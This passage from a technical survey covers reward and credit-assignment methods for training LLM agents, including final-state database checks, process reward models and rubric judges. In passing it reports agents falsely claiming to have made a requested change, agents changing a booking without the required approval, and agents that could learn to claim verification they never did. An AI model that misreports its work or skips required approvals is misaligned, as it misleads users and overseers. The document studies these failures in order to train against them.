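Reward Engine was not used for reinforcement learning, and the agent's parameters never changed. The checks return a list of judgements, so before training on them a developer would have to choose a formula for combining them and decide how to handle missing ones. Leaving missing judgements out of the average could favour an agent that makes its spreadsheet hard to read.

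### ThinkingBox, a check of the final records

Microsoft's ThinkingBox shows that a check of the agent's results can work as a training reward. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, describe 507 customer-service and office-support tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated user and changes records in a database. When the agent finishes, a program compares the database with the one correct final state for that task. The reward is

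V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ,

where each c is 1 if a required condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. One wrong, missing or extra change therefore brings the reward to 0, but the agent may take any route to the right result.

Checking the records themselves exposes failures that look like successes in the trajectory. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an agent that tells a traveller it has requested a quiet room, although the request field in the booking is still empty. Across 12 models, 81% of failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had called a tool that changes records. A careful judge reading the whole trajectory would catch some of these failures, so 81% is not an estimate of how often such a judge would be wrong.

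Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with GRPO on 187 tasks outside the benchmark, with eight attempts per task. They ran the untrained model on each candidate task first and kept those it sometimes passed, with success rates of roughly 8% to 90%. After 50 training steps, they tested the model 20 times on each benchmark task. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, adds the counts of tasks passed:

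| Result on 507 tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts passed | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

In *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), training made the agent more dependable but did not increase the number of tasks it could do at all. In one example, a traveller wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. The untrained model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, while the trained model left the booking unchanged in all 20.

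Two smaller-scale training runs with other Qwen models also raised their scores, so the gain isn't limited to one model. However, the training tasks came from the same kinds of workflow as the benchmark. The results show that a final-state check can train an agent, but Li and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on rubric scores, so we can't tell whether the check trains an agent better than a rubric would.

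### When a final-state check is possible

A developer can use such a check if four conditions hold:

- The starting records are known, and every attempt starts from a fresh copy of them.
- The agent can change the records only through tools that the developer controls.
- The agent can obtain all the information it needs, if necessary by asking a simulated user.
- The task has one correct final state, which somebody has worked out in advance.

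The last condition rules out most open-ended work. Li and colleagues excluded tasks with several defensible outcomes, and their reviewers inspected every remaining task by hand. A refund under a clear policy qualifies if the developer builds a synthetic copy of the payment system. Only the figures in the weekly report qualify, because there is no single correct paragraph about the week's main problem.

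The agent's message to the customer may vary even when the final state is fixed. Thirty of the ThinkingBox tasks therefore add a narrow yes-or-no question for a judge, such as whether the reply states that the quiet room is subject to availability. In the other 477, the final message doesn't affect the result, so an agent that refunds the right amount but tells the customer the wrong one still passes. Training on the database check alone does not reward the agent for reporting its work accurately.

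## How can single steps be judged when there is no right answer to check?

Checking the final records can show that a refund failed, but not which of twenty tool calls caused the failure. Some process rewards address this by scoring every step, which requires someone to define a good step. A program can recompute a completion rate, but there is no list of correct searches for a research report.

### From solution steps to agent steps

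Process supervision began in mathematics, where a step is usually either right or wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used human labels on the steps of model-written solutions to train a *process reward model*, which scores each step separately. Their labels became a widely used dataset, PRM800K.

Labelling steps by hand is slow and expensive, so later projects such as Math-Shepherd estimated the labels instead. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's value is the share of those continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight continuations succeed after line 4 but only one of eight after line 5, the mistake is probably in line 5. Developers often compare whole solutions by their lowest step score, since one wrong step can ruin a proof.

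Judging a step by finishing the task several times from that point works badly for agents. A search query is more or less useful depending on what the agent already knows, rather than true or false. Steps also change the environment. Finishing a maths solution eight times from line 5 takes only computing time, but finishing a refund eight times from the fifth tool call requires eight copies of the payment system, each in the exact state that the first four calls left behind. If the fourth call sent the customer an email, copying the system can't undo that.

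Useful exploration can also look like waste. Suppose the agent writing the weekly report opens three wrong folders before it finds the source rows. Each one ruled out a place to look, but a judge that scores steps by whether they produced anything would mark all three down. If the attempt's score is its lowest step score, the whole attempt would then score low.

### Other subjects, with the answer key at hand

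Even for solutions written without tools, process reward models trained on maths transfer poorly to other subjects. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. A small Llama model wrote 16 solutions per question, each counting as a vote for its answer, and the process reward model weighted the votes. Compared with an unweighted vote, the best-known maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, raised accuracy by 4.8 points in maths but only 0.3 in philosophy and 0.2 in history.

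Zeng and colleagues then trained a model on about 84,000 solutions from all 14 subjects. To label the steps, a larger Llama model read each solution alongside the correct answer and looked for the first step that was incorrect, unverifiable or irrelevant. It labelled that step −1 and each earlier step 1, and later steps were discarded. In law, the trained model improved on the unweighted vote among solutions by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Because the baseline is a vote, this result doesn't show what step scores add to an outcome reward.

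The labels depended heavily on the labelling model's prompt. The researchers checked 90 labelled solutions by hand and estimated that about 75% of the whole dataset was labelled correctly, not far below the roughly 80% estimated for PRM800K. They then removed the reference answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt. For solutions the original labeller had marked entirely correct, agreement with the human check fell from 83% to 7%. Nobody has a reference answer for the weekly report's paragraph on the main problem, so this labelling method can't simply be applied to open-ended work. Its rule for irrelevant steps would also suit agents badly, because it would discard everything the agent did after the first wrong folder.

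### A small rubric for every search

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, give up on asking whether a step is correct and grade it against a rubric. Their method, Principle Process Reward, trains agents that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. A judge based on Qwen3-8B reads the question, the earlier steps, and the current step with its search results. Its instructions name three principles as the most important:

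- The agent takes the right information from the search results.
- It writes a suitable query.
- It makes the right decision about whether to search at all.

The judge picks the principles that apply to the step, adapts them into a short rubric and awards points for each. A step that breaks the required format gets 0. Otherwise,

step score = points earned / points possible.

The judge also decides how many points are possible, so one step may be marked out of 3 and another out of 6.

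In one published example, the agent has to name a rally co-driver who won two world titles with the Finnish head of Toyota's team. Its first search finds the team's head but scores 4 out of 6, because the query could have been more specific. Its second search asks for that man's co-drivers and scores 6 out of 6. In another example, the agent has to say whether King Diamond or Bob Marley comes from Europe, but it searches for the literal word "query" and gets a page about Quaker spiritual exercises. That step scores 1 out of 6, although the final answer is right.

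The King Diamond example also shows how little the judge can verify. The agent wrote from memory that the singer is a German-born American. He is Danish, but the judge accepted the claim as correct in its analysis. Without a reference, a judge can spot a useless search more easily than a false fact recalled from memory.

### Tying the step score to the outcome

A trajectory can consist of sensible steps and still end in a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues therefore combine each step score with the outcome:

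r = step score + outcome − 1,

where the outcome is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The −1 centres the reward around zero, on the assumption that step scores and outcomes each average about one half. A step scored 0.8 earns +0.8 in a successful trajectory and −0.2 in a failed one.

| Step score | Reward if the answer is right | Reward if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
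| 1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.8 |

No step in a failed trajectory can earn a positive reward, so the agent can't collect reward for well-formed searches that don't lead to a correct answer. But this also means that a flawless search earns nothing if the agent later misreads the results. The search for "query" still earns +0.17 because the agent answered correctly from memory.

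The step rewards also add up over the trajectory, and the final answer earns a separate 1 if it is right. One search scored 0.8 followed by a right answer earns 1.8 in total, while two such searches and a right answer earn 2.6. In one published example, the agent must find which coaster stood in front of the roller coaster Drachen Fire. The first search returns the answer, but the agent searches again and the judge gives the second search 3 out of 3. That redundant search earns a reward of 1, as much as the right answer. Xu and colleagues limit the agent to two turns for simple questions and three for questions that need several facts, which leaves little room for redundant searches, but an agent that works for fifty steps would have far more.

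A 3-billion-parameter agent trained this way answered an average of 37.5% of questions exactly right across seven question sets, compared with 32.7% for the best method that rewarded only the answer. The gap was smaller with 7 billion parameters (40.0% compared with 38.1%).

How the two rewards were combined mattered more than either lead. On three sets of mostly single-fact questions, the smaller agent averaged 49.1% with the formula above but 38.4% with the raw step scores. ZeroSearch, which rewards only the answer, averaged 47.1% on the same sets, so badly combined step rewards can be worse than none.

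### How good is the step judge?

The trained judge classified steps as good or bad with an accuracy of 0.613, compared with 0.590 for the same model before training. About half the test steps were good, so guessing would score about 0.5. To label the steps, the researchers had GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B score them, dropped cases where the two disagreed widely, and reviewed the rest by hand. They then labeled every step above the average score good. The accuracy therefore mainly measures agreement with stronger models, whose scores people partly corrected. Splitting at the average also makes the test harsh, because two steps of almost equal quality can get opposite labels.

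With the untrained judge, the 3-billion-parameter agent scored 32.9%, 4.6 points less than with the trained one, and the 7-billion-parameter agent scored 34.9%, below the best outcome-only method. This difference is more likely due to how often the program could read the judges' scores than to the 2.3-point gain in accuracy, which seems too small to explain it. The trained judge almost always produced a readable score, while the untrained judges did so only about 70% to 90% of the time. Qwen3-235B often answered the question instead of grading the step, and its accuracy on the test was 0.116, although it had helped to make the labels.

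The "non-verifiable" in the paper's title refers to the steps, since every training question has a reference answer. For a question without one, a developer would have to use a judge's verdict as the outcome, and a wrong verdict would shift the reward of every step in that trajectory by a full point.

### Rules that read the environment's response

Principle Process Reward gives no positive credit to failed attempts, and early in training nearly all attempts may fail. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter agent at household and shopping tasks. They found that 96.5% failed, and that 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success. Yet human annotators and GPT-4o judged 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts to be informative. This was a broad definition of "informative", because it included any action that the environment executed successfully.

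Their method scores each step by comparing the environment before and after it. GPT-5.6-sol writes 15 yes-or-no rules for each environment before training, five of each type:

- **Evidence:** the step reveals something relevant to the task, such as the location of a required object.
- **Invalidity:** the environment can't parse the action or rejects it, or the action repeats an earlier one without effect.
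- **Execution:** the step completes an operation or subgoal that the task requires.

A program fills in the details of each task and applies the rules, so no judge has to read the steps during training.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a simulated house has to put two pencils in a drawer. The agent goes to the desk and sees a pencil, which counts as evidence, then picks it up, which counts as execution. After putting it in the drawer, the agent returns to the desk and finds no more pencils. This return trip also counts as evidence under one of the rules, because it shows that the agent must look elsewhere, though a general judge might call it wasted. The agent then finds the second pencil on a side table.

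Each type has a fixed budget that the program divides by the number of items. The penalty for an invalid action is

penalty = invalidity budget × (items triggered / items listed).

If a penalty budget of 1 is split equally among five items, an action that triggers one item loses 0.2, and no action can lose more than 1. Doubling the list to ten items would halve the penalty for each item but leave the maximum at 1, whereas in an ordinary weighted sum a longer list would have more influence.

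An agent could still collect evidence points by looking at the same pencil repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate two rewards. The first counts every item that a step triggers, including penalties, and the second counts an evidence or execution item only the first time it is met. The step reward is 0.2 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. If all three budgets are 1, the agent earns 0.2 for first seeing the pencil and 0.04 for a second look, and loses 0.04 for a rejected command. A pointless second look would then cancel out the penalty for a rejected command, unless the look also triggered a rule against repetition, so a developer might want a larger budget for invalid actions.

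Using only first-time credit lowered success in the simulated house from 92.0% to 88.3%, so the small weight on the other reward helped.

### How much of TRCA's gain comes from the rules?

The table shows success rates in the simulated house (ALFWorld) and an online shop (WebShop), averaged over three training runs. GRPO rewards only the outcome. GiGPO and GraphGPO also credit single steps, but they use no rubric and derive the credit from outcomes by comparing similar situations across attempts.

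| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| GraphGPO | 91.7% | 93.3% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| TRCA | 92.0% | 94.5% | 78.4% | 83.8% |

TRCA beats outcome-only GRPO by 7 to 14 points, but it also compares steps taken in similar situations, as GiGPO does, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the rules. TRCA leads GiGPO, the closer comparison, by 5.3 and 3.7 points on the household tasks and by 13.4 and 11.0 on the shopping tasks. GraphGPO uses no rules and comes within about a point of TRCA on the household tasks, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

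The rules work because these environments report exactly what happened. The house environment lists the objects on the desk, and the shop shows which size the agent has selected. For the weekly report, a rule could detect that the agent opened the source file or that the spreadsheet program rejected a formula, but not whether the agent had noticed the week's main problem. Zhang and colleagues also keep the environment's own test of success, so the rules supplement an outcome reward.

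### Criteria that are trained with the agent

Fixed criteria can stop being useful as an agent improves. For example, "Did the agent search?" is useful until the agent learns to search, after which it may still choose the wrong subject or answer too early. *ARCO* trains a model to write three new criteria for each action, given everything that came before. The same model scores the action on each criterion from −1 to 1, and the average is the step score.

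Nobody labels the steps during this training. After an initial phase of imitating rubrics and scores written by GPT-5.4, the rubric model learns from the outcomes of the agent's own attempts by minimising

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ − R)²,

where each s is a step score and R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The policy and the rubric model train on the same attempts, so the scores can follow the agent's changing mistakes. A second term in the loss keeps the wording of the criteria close to that of the initial rubrics. Without it, the model could reduce its error by writing gibberish that happened to produce convenient scores.

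The sum doesn't determine each step's score. In a successful attempt with three steps, scores of 0.9, 0.2 and −0.1 add up to 1, and so do three scores of one third. The model can learn how to divide the total among steps only from patterns across many attempts, for example if searches for the wrong person usually precede wrong answers. Unlike Principle Process Reward, this method can give a good step in a failed attempt a positive score, if other steps bring the total back to zero.

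The tests used two base models and three sets of questions that require several facts to answer. The trained agents beat the best method with a plain right-or-wrong reward in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.8 points. Each test set has 500 questions, so a lead of 1.4 points is seven questions, and the consistency is more persuasive than any single result. In most of these comparisons, rubrics that scored the whole trajectory did worse than the plain reward. The questions have short answers that a program can check, so a trajectory rubric has little to add.

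The Qwen agent scored 3 points lower on HotpotQA, one of the three sets, when step scores were predicted directly without written criteria, and 4.8 points lower when three fixed criteria replaced the written ones. Yet the written criteria were only partly specific to the step. When GPT-4o-mini was given a rubric and four actions from the same attempt, it picked the action the model had written the rubric for in 42% to 55% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing.

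More criteria and larger rubric models didn't help. Nine criteria per step still covered only about three distinct themes, and a rubric model with 0.6 billion parameters trained the agent as well as one with 4 billion. Using the smaller model saves compute, because the rubric model has to run at every step.

### One checklist for the whole task

If each step gets new criteria, it is hard to tell whether the agent is getting closer to its goal. *Web-Shepherd* (Chae et al., 2025) addresses this for agents that use websites. Its model turns the user's instruction into a checklist of subgoals. For an instruction to buy a navy shirt for under $50, the items might be finding a suitable shirt, selecting the colour and completing the purchase. At each step, the model assesses every item as done, in progress or not done, and the step's score is an average over the checklist.

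This checklist gives the agent a stable target, but it can include only subgoals that can be foreseen from the instruction. If the shop requires an account, for example, creating one advances the task without completing any checklist item. Chae and colleagues mainly used the scores to choose between candidate actions while the agent worked, so their results don't measure whether training on these scores works better than training on outcome reward.

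### Grading the process after the agent has finished

Some developers grade the process only after the trajectory is complete. A judge then has evidence that the third folder led to the source rows, which it would not have had when the agent opened the folder. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that fix reported software bugs. Its abstract describes feedback on intermediate steps, but the training reward scores the finished trajectory.

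One model writes a weighted rubric for each bug. Its criteria can cover which files and functions are relevant, what type of edit to make, whether the agent locates the fault before editing and then tests the fix, and how many steps it should need. A second model scores the trajectory on the rubric, giving a total s between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = (1 − γ)s if the software's tests fail,

R = γ + (1 − γ)s if they pass,

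where γ is between 0.5 and 1. With γ = 0.7, a failed attempt with a perfect process gets 0.3, and a successful one with a dreadful process gets 0.7. No amount of good conduct can lift a failed attempt above a successful one. Within each class, the rubric decides the order.

This also protects an agent that finds an unexpected fix. If the rubric specifies one function and the agent correctly fixes the bug in another, the attempt loses some process credit but still scores higher than every failed attempt. When all the attempts in a group fail, though, the advantages depend only on the rubric, however small its weight in the formula.

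On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, training with this reward instead of the test result alone raised the success rate from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model. In each comparison, both training runs started from the same checkpoint. Each gain amounts to only 12 or 13 issues, but the agents also used about 10% fewer tokens, so longer attempts don't explain the improvement. The scoring model learned from pairs of trajectories that a judge had ranked, partly by test results and partly by a larger model's assessment of the process. No one checked in these experiments whether experienced programmers would prefer the same trajectories.

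All the steps in an attempt still share one advantage. DRACO and Dr.Credit address this by dividing a verdict on the whole attempt among its steps. Han and colleagues instead use their scorer to judge steps while the trained agent is working. The agent proposes several next actions, the scorer rates the trajectory as it would stand after each one, and the agent carries out the action with the highest rating. This guided search raised the larger model's success rate from 63.5% to 71.2%. Running several complete attempts and choosing among them reached 69.9% and took 64 minutes per issue, compared with 37 for the guided search. The guided search helped the larger model more than the rubric reward had in training, but it needs extra computation for every new issue.

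*Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric-based process reward to grade how well a software agent verifies its own work along the whole trajectory. This gives training a signal where the outcome reward has none. An agent trained with it solved 69.7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. An earlier agent from the same project reached 67.5% with a different reward, but it used a weaker base model, so the 2.2-point difference doesn't measure the gain from grading verification.

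Verification is a promising thing to grade in open-ended work, because a judge can often see whether the agent checked a result even when it can't tell whether the result is right. For the weekly report, a criterion could require the agent to recompute the completion rate from the source rows before delivering the file. Google's misapplied penalty suggests that the evidence should come from the log of tool calls. Otherwise, the agent could learn to write "I have verified the figures" without checking them.

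## How does a verdict on the whole attempt reach the steps that earned it?

A judge that grades a finished trajectory has evidence of how each decision turned out, but plain GRPO gives every step the same advantage. If the agent writing the weekly report calculates the completion rate correctly and then invents a figure in the summary, training either reinforces both steps or discourages both. In an attempt with dozens of steps, a single score provides very little information about which ones to repeat.

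*Credit assignment* means determining how much each step contributed to the final score. A rubric can help because it gives a separate verdict for each criterion, and each verdict usually depends on a few steps. In the example, the calculation determines whether the completion rate is right, and the summary determines whether the report contains an invented figure.

### From verdicts to step advantages

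Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, use these verdicts to train an agent without any outcome signal. Neither a test of success nor a reference answer affects the reward. The agent makes six attempts at each task, and GPT-5.4 acts as the judge:

1. It proposes criteria from the task alone.
2. It reads each attempt and proposes further criteria, based on what that attempt got wrong.
3. It merges the proposals into one set for the whole group.
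4. It marks each attempt on each criterion as a pass, a fail or not applicable.
5. It names the steps responsible for each pass or fail.

A program drops every criterion that no attempt failed and computes the reward from the rest:

R = (passes − fails) / (passes + fails).

The score is twice the share of applicable criteria passed, minus 1, so an attempt with six passes and two fails gets 0.5. Because this only rescales the share, GRPO would compute the same advantages from the share itself. The criteria have no weights, so paying the wrong person lowers the score no more than making an unnecessary call.

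The judge must cite the steps whose removal or change would have altered the verdict. It must cite at least one step for every pass or fail, even if the fault is an omission. For example, if the agent never opened the source file, the judge cites the point where it should have opened it.

Each step then gets a weight w. If the attempt's advantage A is zero or positive, w is the step's pass share, the fraction of the criteria citing it that passed. If A is negative, w is the fraction that failed. A step that no criterion cites gets the average pass share of the cited steps, or 1 minus that average if A is negative.

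GRPO would give the advantage A to each of the N tokens that the agent wrote in its steps, a total of A × N. DRACO keeps this total but gives step j only the fraction w_j / Σw of it, then divides that amount among the step's n_j tokens. Every token in step j therefore has the advantage

a_j = A × N × w_j / (n_j × Σw).

Suppose a weekly report took three steps, and the criteria citing them had pass shares of 1, 0.5 and 0. The weights add up to 1.5 whether A is +1 or −1:

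| Step | Tokens | Pass share | Advantage, A = +1 | Step total | Advantage, A = −1 | Step total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the source file | 100 | 1 | 3.33 | 333 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds the table | 300 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 167 | −0.56 | −167 |
| Writes the summary | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.33 | −333 |
| All steps | 500 | | | 500 | | −500 |

Plain GRPO would give every token +1 or −1, which also adds up to 500 or −500. Dividing by n_j keeps a step from having more influence just because it has more tokens. The table-building step has half the weight of the first step, so its total is half as large, and that total is spread over three times as many tokens.

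Training never penalizes a step in an attempt that scores above its group's average or rewards a step in one that scores below it. If the report beats the average despite the invented figure in its summary, training neither rewards nor penalizes the summary. It treats opening the right file the same way when the report scores below average.

Each step's weight usually rests on little evidence, since only one criterion cites the median step. In one logged attempt of seven steps, a single broad criterion passed and cited six of the steps. No other criterion cited the first two steps, so they got a perfect pass share and three times the influence of the weakest steps.

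### What step credit added

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which an agent writes code to do tasks such as approving payment requests from coworkers. The benchmark checks the results with unit tests, which DRACO uses only for evaluation. The normal test split has 168 tasks, and the challenge split has 417, including some with apps that the agent didn't see in training. The last column shows results on a banking version of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark on which the agent did not train.

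| Training reward | Normal | Normal, all three runs | Challenge | τ-bench banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 69.4% | 47.6% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| Outcome (unit tests) | 80.0% | 63.3% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 64.7% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9% | 65.5% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| Dynamic rubric | 82.1% | 66.3% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| Dynamic rubric, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3% | 72.8% | 61.5% | 20.4% |

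On the normal split, step credit alone added 0.8 points over the fixed rubric and dynamic criteria alone added 1.0, but together they added 4.2. They work better together because, under the formula, step credit can tell good steps from bad ones only if an attempt passes some criteria and fails others. The agent soon met nearly all the fixed criteria, and by the last quarter of training, 92% of attempts had unanimous verdicts. Averaged over training, the figure was 76% with the fixed rubric and 48% with the dynamic one. The run with a fixed rubric and step credit is therefore a very weak test of step credit.

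Dynamic criteria stay harder to meet because most of them are specific to one task. Of the distinct criteria the judge scored, 84% applied to only one task each. For example, in a task about following the artists in a user's own playlists, one criterion was that the agent used only that user's playlists.

The 3.2 points that step credit added to the dynamic rubric amount to about five tasks. The scores average three neighbouring checkpoints from a training run, and in the comparison runs those checkpoints typically differed by about 2 points, so a second training run could easily change the gap. Some of the gap may also come from how the formula treats step length. When the verdicts are unanimous, the formula gives every step an equal total, so with A = +1 the three steps above would get 1.67, 0.56 and 1.67 per token. This matches GRPO only if the steps are equally long, although Gandhi and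 colleagues describe the two as identical. The paper doesn't include a run with equal totals for all steps, which would show how much the judge's citations contribute.

The differences are much smaller on the challenge split, where DRACO beat the plain fixed rubric by 1.0 point, or about four tasks. The fixed rubric was more consistent there, completing 45.6% of tasks in all three runs compared with DRACO's 43.9%. The gains transferred modestly to τ-bench, where DRACO beat the base model by 4.6 points, or four or five of the 97 tasks, and the fixed rubric achieved most of that gain.

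### Can a rubric replace the outcome?

DRACO beats training on the unit tests by 5.3 points, which is surprising because the benchmark uses those same tests to measure success. This is probably because a rubric can still separate a careful attempt from a careless one when all six pass the tests. GPT-5.4 is also a stronger model than the agent, and its criteria bring some of its knowledge into training.

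Other comparisons are less favourable to DRACO. Random rewards raised the score on the normal split by 4.6 points, to 74.0%, so that much of DRACO's 15.9-point gain over the base model may not depend on what the reward measures. With an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, DRACO scored 62.9%, while the published score for SALT, a method that divides the unit-test result among the steps, is 66.2%. So an outcome signal still seems useful when a developer has one and can distribute it well among the steps.

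AppWorld also gives the judge a lot of evidence. The apps' responses appear in the trajectory, so the judge can often see whether a payment went through. In the weekly report, the judge would have to notice, without an error message, that the agent had filtered out the wrong rows.

Gandhi and colleagues also avoided using test results to choose which agent to keep. They reported the last three checkpoints of each run rather than the best-scoring ones.

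### A policy that judges itself

Judging with GPT-5.4 cost $1,607 over 100 training steps, compared with $316 when the policy judged its own attempts. To guard against generous scoring, the policy reasoned before judging and scored each attempt three times, and a criterion counted as passed only if it passed all three times.

This version completed 81.1% of tasks on the normal split and scored highest of any version on τ-bench, at 21.1%. It was less dependable on the challenge split, where it completed 36.9% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 43.9% for the version judged by GPT-5.4 and 40.4% for the version with the outcome reward.

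To measure the leniency, Gandhi and colleagues had the policy redo 60,689 of GPT-5.4's verdicts with a single call and no reasoning. The two agreed on 89.4%, while a judge that passed everything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 on 72.0%. The policy passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed but failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. It also grew more lenient, as the share of GPT-5.4's fails that it passed rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of training to 34.9% in the last. No person checked the verdicts, so these figures show only how often the policy disagreed with a stronger model.

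A lenient judge can reorder the attempts within a group. If it overlooks both faults in one report and catches the only fault in another, the worse report gets the higher reward. Gandhi and colleagues nonetheless consider leniency the milder kind of error, because in their view it narrows the differences between attempts without reordering them.

The policy was weaker at choosing criteria than at applying them. When it merged the proposals for a group, it kept 15.3 criteria on average, compared with GPT-5.4's 6.3, and many of the extra ones were criteria that every attempt passed.

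### Crediting new evidence

*Dr.Credit*, which trains an 8-billion-parameter research agent, connects criteria to steps differently. Its judge uses the rubric that grades the report to check each page the agent opened for what it added towards each criterion, without trying to determine which steps caused the final verdicts.

For every criterion, the judge keeps a list of the points that earlier pages supported. A page earns 0.5 if it supplies important new evidence for the criterion, 0.2 if the evidence is new but partial, and 0 if it adds nothing. A search earns the credit of the pages it led to, plus 0.1 for each criterion supported by the preview text of a result the agent never opened. No turn can earn more than 1.

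Suppose one criterion is that the answer explains how well heat pumps work in cold weather. The agent opens a page with field tests at −20 °C, which earns 0.5. The next page repeats the same figures and earns 0. A third page adds that older heat pumps perform much worse and earns 0.2. If one search found all three pages, the search earns their total, 0.7.

A program normalises these credits across all the research turns in the group, as GRPO does with rewards, and adds each result to the finished report's advantage. If the group's turns have a mean credit of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the search gets +1.6 and the repetitive page gets −1.2. If the report's advantage is −0.5, the totals are +1.1 and −1.7. Training can therefore reinforce a good search in an attempt that ended badly, which is impossible under DRACO's formula. The turn that writes the report gets only the report's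 advantage.

The developers compared this with ordinary GRPO from the same starting checkpoint, with the same data and report reward:

| Training | DeepRubric, held-out tasks | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | ResearchRubrics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, report reward only | 67.4 | 75.4 | 43.2 | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| Dr.Credit | 70.6 | 79.8 | 46.1 | 50.3 | 61.7 |

The lists of earlier evidence seem essential. On the first three benchmarks, removing the turn credit lowered scores by 3.5 points on average, and keeping the credit but judging each page without its history lowered them by 3.0. Rewarding relevant pages helped little unless the judge also checked that they were new.

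The agent also learned to stop sooner, with attempts shortening from about 13 turns to 8 during training. The whole run took 64 hours, compared with 75 for GRPO, despite an average of 29 extra judging tasks per attempt. Attempts became shorter because the normalisation puts a turn that finds nothing new below the average whenever other turns in the group earn credit. A search that rules out a false lead also earns 0, however much it helps the agent decide where to look next, while a page earns credit even if the agent never uses it in the report.

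### Separate credit for each criterion

Opposite pushes within one attempt are also possible without judging the evidence turn by turn. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, keep a separate advantage for every criterion:

credit = weight × (verdict − group's average verdict) / total positive weight,

where the verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Take two criteria of equal weight, each met by half the answers in the group. An answer that meets only the first gets +0.25 for that criterion and −0.25 for the other. The sum is 0, so GRPO would learn nothing from this answer. CoCA reinforces the tokens most relevant to the first criterion and discourages those most relevant to the second.

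To estimate how relevant each token is to a criterion, CoCA adds the criterion to the prompt and measures how much the model's prediction at that token changes. The verdict still has to determine whether the token should become more or less likely. Training the model instead to imitate the predictions it makes with the rubric in the prompt lowered its average over seven medical and science benchmarks from 55.3 to 50.4. CoCA improved on ordinary rubric training by an average of 4.2%, but this result covers only single answers, which have no tool calls whose effects appear many steps later.

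### If the judge names the wrong steps

In the three-step example, suppose the judge confuses the first and last steps. The summary with the invented figure gets an advantage of 3.33 per token, and opening the right file gets 0, where plain GRPO would have given both +1. The total is still 500 and no sign has changed, so DRACO's guarantees do not prevent this mistake.

Random mistakes in assigning credit to steps make training noisier but partly cancel out over many attempts, while consistent mistakes do not. For instance, a judge may tend to blame the step where a fault becomes visible. If the agent filters out the wrong rows in step 4 and therefore reports a wrong completion rate of 92% in step 9, blaming step 9 teaches it to avoid stating a completion rate and does little to correct the filtering.

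Neither DRACO nor Dr.Credit tests its attributions against human judgments. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that better task scores don't show that the credit reached the right steps. Dr.Credit varies the credit values and finds that the sign of the combined advantage stays the same for at least 96.6% of turns in the settings it lists. The judge's assessments stay fixed throughout, however, so this doesn't show whether they were right.

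The best outside evidence comes from software agents. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four OpenAI models mark the first mistake in 47 failed attempts to fix bugs. They restarted the agent repeatedly from just before and just after the marked steps. If a marked step caused the failure, the agent should succeed less often when restarted after that step than before it.

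For 66% of the steps that the judges marked, the success rate did not drop. Only 7 of 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. In that step, the agent usually read something and adopted a wrong diagnosis. Code edits made up 31% of the steps that the judges marked but only 6% of the steps with the largest drop.

The figure of 7 in 188 understates the judges' ability. In 30 of the 47 failures, the agent's chances of success declined over many steps, and in simulations even the full restart procedure found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. DRACO's judge also has an easier task, because it can cite several steps and has to explain only one criterion at a time. It can find where a report states an invented figure just by reading the text, but to find why a calculation went wrong, it has to identify the decisive step, which Shen and colleagues' judges did badly.

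Comparing attributions with human labels might not settle the matter either. One person with a software background marked mistakes in some of the same attempts, and the success rate did not drop for five of the ten labels the researchers tested. Human labels may be a better reference for a simpler question, such as which requirement a step serves. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) collects such labels for computer-use agents and compares judges' answers with them.

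### Restarting instead of asking

Restarts can also supply the training signal. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FACT*, train agents to edit videos, where a project can be restored to any earlier state. From the same saved state, they carry out different actions, let the same policy finish each version several times, and score the finished videos against a rubric for the request. The credit of an action is

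average final score after this action − average final score after the policy's usual actions.

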